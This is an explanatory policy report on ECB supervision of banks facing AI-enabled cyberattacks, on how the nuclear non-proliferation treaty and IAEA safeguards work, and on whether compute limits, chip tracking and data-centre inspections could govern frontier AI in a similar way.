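The letter mostly contains suggestions, but the ECB has strong powers over a bank that does too little. It can require the bank to fix problems or hold more capital, restrict its business, and remove its directors. If the bank ignores a binding decision, the ECB can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months.

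But a bank can follow every instruction and still become less safe if attacks become more common. Suppose a successful attack shuts a bank down for four days once every 30 years, an average of 0.13 days a year. If the bank cuts its recovery time to two days, but AI raises the rate to one successful attack every ten years, the average rises to 0.2 days. Customers would be without service for longer, even though the bank would do better in a repeat of the 2024 test.

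Shortening interruptions may still make a financial crisis less likely. In the American simulation, the shortage of cash grew as the attack went on, so two short attacks in different years would probably do less harm than a single long attack. This is a good reason for the ECB to concentrate on recovery, even though it cannot say how likely an attack is.

Testing banks individually can also miss shared problems. A bank might plan to move its payments to a second cloud provider if the first fails, which could work for one bank but not if 50 tried it on the same morning. A better test would have many banks and their main suppliers recover at the same time, while payments between them were failing. That would be difficult to organise, and a full rehearsal on live systems could cause some of the disruption it was meant to prevent.

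#### Funds and the AI boom

Supervisors know much more about banks' loans than about other investors' investments in AI. In November, the ECB told finance ministers that lending to AI-related firms came to about €62 billion, or 1.2% of euro area banks' total commitments to companies. The estimate covers chipmakers, software developers and data centres. It leaves out loans that reach AI companies through other firms and loans to some data centres that official statistics class as property businesses.

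The true figure is therefore probably higher, unless many of the software developers have little to do with AI. Even doubled, it would be only 2.4% of the total. Banks' links with investment funds and other lenders are a more serious uncertainty. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that banks could suffer through these links even if they had little direct exposure to AI.

The ECB has few ways to act on that warning outside banking. It can make banks in a euro area country hold more capital against risks to the whole system if it thinks the national authority has required too little, but it has no such power over investment funds, pension funds or insurers. The ECB (2026) announced on 19 November that it would keep banks' capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. This seems defensible because banks lend little directly to AI companies, but it leaves the less visible risks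 mostly to other authorities.

#### AI developers and software companies

The ECB has no authority over the companies that build frontier models. It cannot inspect a model before release, delay its release, or require the developer to let European banks use it for defence. It could order a bank to stop using a model it considered unsafe, and the developer might change the product to keep its banking customers. But this would not stop criminals from attacking banks with models that banks don't use.

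In its July warning, the ESRB called for a coordinated effort that includes AI developers, software makers, security firms and the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs. The ECB has no authority over most of them, including many that banks depend on for patches.

By December some critics wanted faster action. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The ECB could respond to the first demand itself, for instance by sending banks lessons from their action plans before it finishes the full comparison. It would need help from other authorities with the second, because alone it can only press banks to demand better service or find another supplier.

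## How nuclear non-proliferation works

The Cold War agreements that Lagarde offered as a model work largely by controlling two metals. A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting enough of either is usually the hardest part of building one. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations, or to about 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. The same plants can serve a power station or a bomb programme, so banning the technology would have meant giving up much of civil nuclear energy.

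### The bargain in the treaty

The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. More than 190 states have joined. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

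The table summarises the main terms, using the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office.

| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states must not hand over nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept checks on all their nuclear material, and no member may supply them with such material, or special equipment for making it, without those checks |
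| IV | All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should share the technology |
| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests |

States without nuclear weapons renounce them immediately and accept inspections, while the five nuclear-weapon states promise only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline or inspectors. Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through separate agreements and decisions by Washington and Moscow, but all five states still have arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February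 2026.

Articles IV and X together leave a gap in the treaty. A member can legally build an enrichment plant, collect uranium close to weapons grade while under inspection, and then give notice that it is leaving. Other governments would have three months to respond. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

### How inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out the checks, known as safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency its plant designs. Operators then record every delivery, shipment and loss. Inspectors compare these records with what they count and measure on site. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,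 shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 on-site checks in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals.

The aim is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for waste. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) sets out the agency's targets for how soon it should notice a loss.

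| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

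The times in the third column are for a state that has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. The agency can accept slower detection in countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium metal, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is a significant quantity. If the operator took it all in one night, the inspectors should have found out within a month. If the operator took 700 grams a month, each month's loss would be far below 8 kg, but the total would reach 8.4 kg by the end of the year. So the inspectors also have to draw up a balance for the whole year.

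Measurement errors make diversion much harder to detect in a large reprocessing plant, where plutonium moves through pipes and tanks. Cochran put the usual discrepancy at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium passing through. The accounts of a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year could therefore be off by 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen anything. He estimated that a state with a plant of this size could divert enough for a bomb in about a month without being caught. Cameras and seals matter most in such plants because inspectors can't tell from the accounts alone whether plutonium has been diverted.

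Cochran also pointed out that a month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a prepared state would need to turn the metal into bomb parts. Even detection on the first day would leave little time for diplomacy. Inspections protect other countries mainly by making a government expect to be caught before it has a usable arsenal.

The quantities are disputed too. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, arguing that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with 1 kg of plutonium. They also estimated that a state with little expertise would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The agency's figure of 8 kg therefore looks more reasonable for a state's first bomb than for one made by an experienced designer.

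The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. He calculates that the IAEA would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often if it adopted that figure. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so member states have a financial reason to keep its current figure.

#### Looking for what a state has not declared

Accurate accounts of declared plants don't reveal plants that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to the sites they had been visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how the discovery exposed the limits of the system. The agency, which had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, now also had to check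 whether they were complete.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a further agreement that each state can choose to accept. It gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access to more places, including sites with no declared nuclear material, where they can take samples to look for traces of enrichment or reprocessing. Without the protocol, inspectors can vouch only for the material a government has declared, but once it is in force, the agency may eventually conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

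The agency had reached that broader conclusion for 75 states by June 2026 and was still working on it for another 63, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, so the agency can give its strongest assurance for fewer than half of them. Many of the others have hardly any nuclear material.

States with nuclear weapons face much lighter checks. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which plants to offer for inspection and may withdraw material from safeguards, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

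### Export controls and security guarantees

Inspectors have trouble finding an enrichment plant that nobody has told them about, and centrifuges made such plants easier to hide. Cochran cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would take up about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and use less than 100 kilowatts. But centrifuges spin extremely fast and need special materials and precisely made parts, which few countries could produce when the treaty began. Controlling the sale of those parts is often easier than finding the finished plant.

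Article III provides the legal basis for these controls, but supplier countries drew up the equipment lists themselves. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on which goods need a licence and what conditions to attach. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, though they exempted India in 2008. Each government enforces the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own laws.

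The controls slowed many programmes but did not stop all of them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs from a Dutch enrichment plant while working for one of its contractors and used them to help Pakistan enrich uranium. His network later bought parts from companies in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Security guarantees reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build them, but the United States promised to defend both countries, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that trusts such a promise has less reason to pay for an arsenal or alarm its neighbours by building one. The protector can also threaten to withdraw the guarantee. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for defence, to stop work towards a bomb.

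Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that treaties were one of several tools the United States used to try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also used alliances, sanctions and preventive attacks, and applied such measures to friends as well as enemies. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to restrain its own allies. The two superpowers could cooperate on this while competing over almost everything else because neither gained from having more nuclear states.

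### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he saw the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb. Kennedy was warning of a danger, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty prevented. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them.

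Several states have given up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s. Libya gave up its secret programme in 2003, and the IAEA helped to verify this. Ukraine's experience may discourage other states from disarming. In return for it joining the treaty, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia later invaded.

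North Korea, the only country that has left the treaty, is its clearest failure. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that it was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb three years later. The inspectors had warned other governments, but those governments could not agree on a way to stop North Korea that they were willing to use.

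In Syria, the IAEA largely missed a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Syria's state news agency reported that, nearly two decades later, the government and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to settle the remaining questions (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

#### Iran

Iran had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should be able to notice within a month if about 42 kg of the enriched uranium, enough for one significant quantity, disappeared.

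On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but an agreement on wider inspections collapsed, and inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. By mid-November the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months and had inspected only the Bushehr power station since the February attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that Iran said it could not discuss inspections while under threat.

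The agency cannot make Iran open the other sites. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response. Military attacks may destroy plants, but in this case they also ended the checks that showed where the uranium was.

### How much the treaty itself achieved

Sceptics argue that the NPT attracted states that didn't want the bomb anyway. If so, its members' good record is weak evidence that the treaty works. The CSIS analysis still concludes that the treaty probably helped, because inspections exposed information about some secret programmes and gave other governments grounds to act.

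Statistical studies disagree on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to do so. Members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

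That is a large difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a factor missing from their analysis would have to be very influential to reverse it. Such a factor could exist, though, because governments that want a bomb try to hide their intentions. The method also can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effect of outside pressure. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop its weapons plans. Its later restraint could be due to the treaty, American pressure, or both.

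Historians have become more doubtful that the treaty's bargain was the main reason it succeeded. Gavin (2019) writes in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that newer research on how hard the United States pushed other countries has done much to undermine that idea. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly attribute the treaty's Cold War success to collusion between the superpowers, which constrained their allies. But France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after the Cold War, so superpower collusion cannot be the whole explanation.

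The treaty and the pressure probably depended on each other. An inspector's report would have had little effect if powerful states had not been willing to act. Those states would also have found it harder to spot a secret programme and persuade others to impose sanctions without inspections and a rule that nearly every country had accepted.

### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The 2015 conference failed because of a dispute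 over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

The failure did not change any member's legal duties, and inspections elsewhere continued, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed each failure on a single regional issue and argued that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Other disagreements make that harder. Viet said there had been difficulties with more than one section of the text, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

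## Whether AI could be governed like nuclear weapons

Lagarde asked for AI governance like the Cold War non-proliferation agreements but did not say what it would limit. Her request could mean three things. Governments could restrict who may hold dangerous models, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. They could ban everyone from building models above a certain size and send inspectors to check. Or rivals could accept common rules for models that both sides keep building, as Washington and Moscow capped their arsenals without giving them up.

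The word "non-proliferation" suggests restricting who holds the models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this, and compares it to how the NPT united rival powers to keep bomb material away from terrorists. States would stop hostile groups from getting advanced chips or trained model files. But such restrictions can also shut out allies, as the American order did in June. The six highest-scoring model developers are all American or Chinese, according to a Stanford index cited in the Bundesbank's *From heritage to renewal*, so Europe would probably join such a treaty as a region without the technology. Europe would need a promise of access for its banks, similar to the NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear energy.

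In her October speech, Lagarde seemed to have common rules in mind, because she cited the limits the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while they were rivals. Under such rules, the United States and China might both test a new model's ability to attack banks before allowing its release. European banks could keep using the models, but the rules would not bind criminals who already had one.

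Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, also likened AI to the nuclear bomb and called for international agreements, according to LCP's *L’intelligence artificielle, c’est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire* (2026).

### The AI equivalents of uranium and inspectors

Most detailed proposals focus on chips, because chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Governments can count chips and limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

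| Nuclear system | Candidate in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | A finished model can run on a few chips, without the thousands that trained it |
| The amount needed for a bomb | A limit on training compute | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Inspectors and sensors in data centres | Much of the equipment is unproven |
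| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Export controls on chips and the machines that make them | Far fewer suppliers |
| IAEA | An international AI agency | No agency has comparable powers |

New chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because they have so few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. If the governments concerned agreed, they could track every new chip from the factory to a known data centre.

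Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they might detect nuclear material. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify the owners of many others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, whereas the accounts of a large plutonium plant are typically off by 0.5% to 1%. A treaty would reduce the gap by requiring owners to declare their chips, which they do not have to do now.

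### How inspectors could check an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most complete proposals, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored data centre. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary.

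Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent human extinction, so their limits are much stricter than a treaty to protect banks would need. Two widely available models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took four to five times as much compute as their draft treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, that it would end the American lead in AI, and that inspections could expose secrets.

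Inspectors would have to check that known data centres were doing what their owners declared, and also find any data centres that nobody had declared. For Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, states could build six largely separate kinds of check:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
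- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. The technical checks need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, and some of that research has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current flowing into an Nvidia chip to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. These records would give inspectors evidence about that site but would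 not help them find a secret one.

Governments would not have to wait for all this equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. Barnett suggests that if the two sides still did not trust the checks, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that they were off. This would be convincing, but it would be expensive because the chips would stop earning money from permitted work.

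#### Finding a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that hidden data centres would be the first serious weakness. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, though its cooling equipment would look unusually large for a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

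A secret centrifuge plant may be harder to spot than a data centre of 10,000 chips, because it could take up a quarter of the space and use one-hundredth of the electricity. But useful AI training can also happen on a much smaller scale. The table shows how many chips could finish a training run in nine and a half months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's usual maximum. It also shows how visible Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of that size to be.

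| Size of training run | Chips needed | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | Difficult to conceal |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Its cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore require inspectors to find individual containers, which is why Scher and colleagues want to control groups of more than 16 chips. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit.

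A higher limit is easier to enforce but may miss the models that matter. Four proposals in the comparison name a figure for a ban, and two of them set it at 10²⁷ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban at 10²⁷ would not have covered those models.

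### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A limit on compute also loses force over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

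C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b how good the algorithms are. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same while b rises by 0.297, ln F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed therefore shrinks by a factor of about six (e^1.77) every year.

Suppose governments decide that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is dangerous, and ban training runs of that size. With sixfold progress each year, the same capability becomes much cheaper:

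| Years after the ban | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed to train it in nine and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 46 |

If the limit stays at 10²⁶ operations, developers can soon build a dangerous model legally. After three years, a training run just under the limit would produce a model that would have taken over 2 × 10²⁸ operations when the ban began. If governments lower the limit to keep up, within a year they have to find sites that satellites tend to miss. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem. If bomb-making improved at the same rate, the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon would shrink to 37 grams in three years.

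The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got it from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. If the improvement were threefold each year, near the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the model in the example would need about 370 chips after three years. That would give governments more time, but the site would still be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

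Governments could also try to slow progress in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that limits on compute might do this, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit some AI research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what scientists were working on, and Barnett expects this to become much harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

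For banks, though, a limit might not have to keep pace with algorithms forever. A model that can find a certain kind of flaw becomes less dangerous once banks have repaired their flaws of that kind.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, inspectors could help to verify that it was gone, but a developer cannot prove to other governments that it has deleted a model. According to Barnett, the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and saves older versions.

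No treaty could recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments could still restrict future releases, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. European banks may want such models as a backup, which gives them a particular reason to agree.

Harmful and useful AI are also hard to separate. Inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. But a bank looking for weaknesses in its payment system needs the same AI ability as a thief looking to exploit them. A treaty that banned models with that ability would stop banks from using them for defence as well as thieves from using them to attack. If the treaty allowed them, someone would have to decide which users to trust, as Anthropic and the American government did with Mythos.

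These differences explain much of the criticism of an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many pointed out that software is hard to monitor, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions do. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the IAEA gets its authority from physical evidence, because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. Without comparable evidence, an AI agency would copy the IAEA's structure but lack its authority.

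Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments accepted intrusive inspections later. An AI agency could likewise begin with the largest data centres and expand. This is a good answer to the view that the agency must work perfectly from the start, but the IAEA took decades to develop, whereas the limit on compute in the example above became hard to enforce within a year.

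History also suggests that rivals will reject a deal that keeps one of them ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China might similarly see a freeze on AI as a way to protect the American lead.

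### Whether AI can be limited if it cannot be stopped

Lagarde said in Venice that Europe could not stop AI even with sound regulation, and then called for something like non-proliferation. If dangerous models will spread whatever governments do, a treaty to stop them from spreading seems pointless.

The best reply is that a treaty can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a technology, as nuclear export controls often did. Delay is especially valuable to banks. Suppose a new model finds 240 serious flaws in a bank's software, and the bank can repair 40 a month. If criminals get a similar model after two months, 160 flaws are still open. If a treaty delays them by six months, the bank has time to repair all 240.

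But the bank has to know where the flaws are, so euro area banks' lack of access to Mythos mattered. If a treaty kept such models from European banks as well as criminals, the banks would lose much of the benefit of the delay. Lagarde's proposal is therefore consistent with her remark, but it would help Europe's banks only if the treaty gave them early access.

The answer also depends on which models she meant. Existing open-weight models are already beyond control, but a future model that needs 100,000 chips would require someone to build a very large data centre, and the governments of the United States and China could prevent that if they both wanted to.

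### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should focus on something other than limiting who has capable AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Keeping the models in a few hands would therefore take unprecedented international cooperation, and people with bad intentions could ignore the rules.

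Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that non-proliferation can make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, many products will depend on each model, and a single weakness in it could affect them all. Banks that share a supplier have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. Much of what the ECB asked banks to do in July fits this approach, including repairing flaws faster and rehearsing the loss of a cloud service.

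AI has improved greatly since that essay. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the same authors and Rishi Bommasani, calls AI transformative, expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly and takes seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. It still argues for resilience, which it describes as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The case for resilience is strong in banking, where supervisors already know how to test recovery and no treaty is needed first. It is weaker if attacks multiply faster than defences improve, because a bank that recovers sooner from each attack can still lose more over a year. Rules that kept the best tools from some attackers would then help, as long as defenders could still use those tools. Resilience would still protect banks if those rules failed.

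### The standards that finance already uses

Central bankers cooperate across borders in a way that is much less ambitious than the NPT. In 1974 the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries waiting for payments that never came. Central banks responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards, such as how much capital banks should hold. The standards have no legal force, so members have to write them into their own laws. The committee publishes reviews of how well each has done so. The Financial Stability Board works in a similar way across the wider financial system.

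The Basel Committee cannot force its members to follow its banking standards. In 2014 its reviewers gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", and nobody could fine the EU for it. But members have a reason to follow most of the standards, because other countries are more willing to admit foreign banks they believe are sound.

This approach suits the common rules that Lagarde seemed to describe in October. The United States, China and the ECB all belong to both bodies, so the people who would need to agree on the rules already meet. They could agree that large banks must have a tested backup for any AI model they rely on and must share information about serious AI failures. They could also tell banks to buy only from developers that allow independent safety tests. Developers that wanted to sell to banks would then have a commercial reason to accept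 the tests, even without a treaty.

Such standards would do little about criminals or hostile states, which bank regulators do not supervise. Standards can also be too weak. Many banks that met the Basel standards before 2008 turned out to have too little capital. Common standards could make the use of AI in finance safer, but they could not control the spread of dangerous models.

### Where governments and companies stand

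As of early December 2026, no treaty limited the building of powerful AI models. The Next Web noted in June that neither the G7 nor any other existing institution provided the kind of coordination Lagarde wanted. G7 leaders asked officials that month to study AI's effects on financial stability, but a study would not restrict AI development, and China is not a member of the group.

The American government has preferred to act alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. It is still willing to restrict the technology through export controls, where it sets the terms itself. China has been more open to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with an emphasis on giving more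 countries access to the technology. The proposal is closer to the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy than to its ban on new nuclear powers.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not set up inspections to check compliance.

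A wider agreement would need more trust than there is now. Lagarde described the problem in her Bologna lecture in March, saying that the share of trade among the G20 economies hit by new tariffs and import restrictions had risen more than fourfold in a year. Governments that use trade as a weapon may be reluctant to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. But Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, so mistrust alone does not rule out a deal.

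Some American politicians want a ban without waiting for other countries. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems that show certain warning signs. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A national ban could slow the leading companies, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

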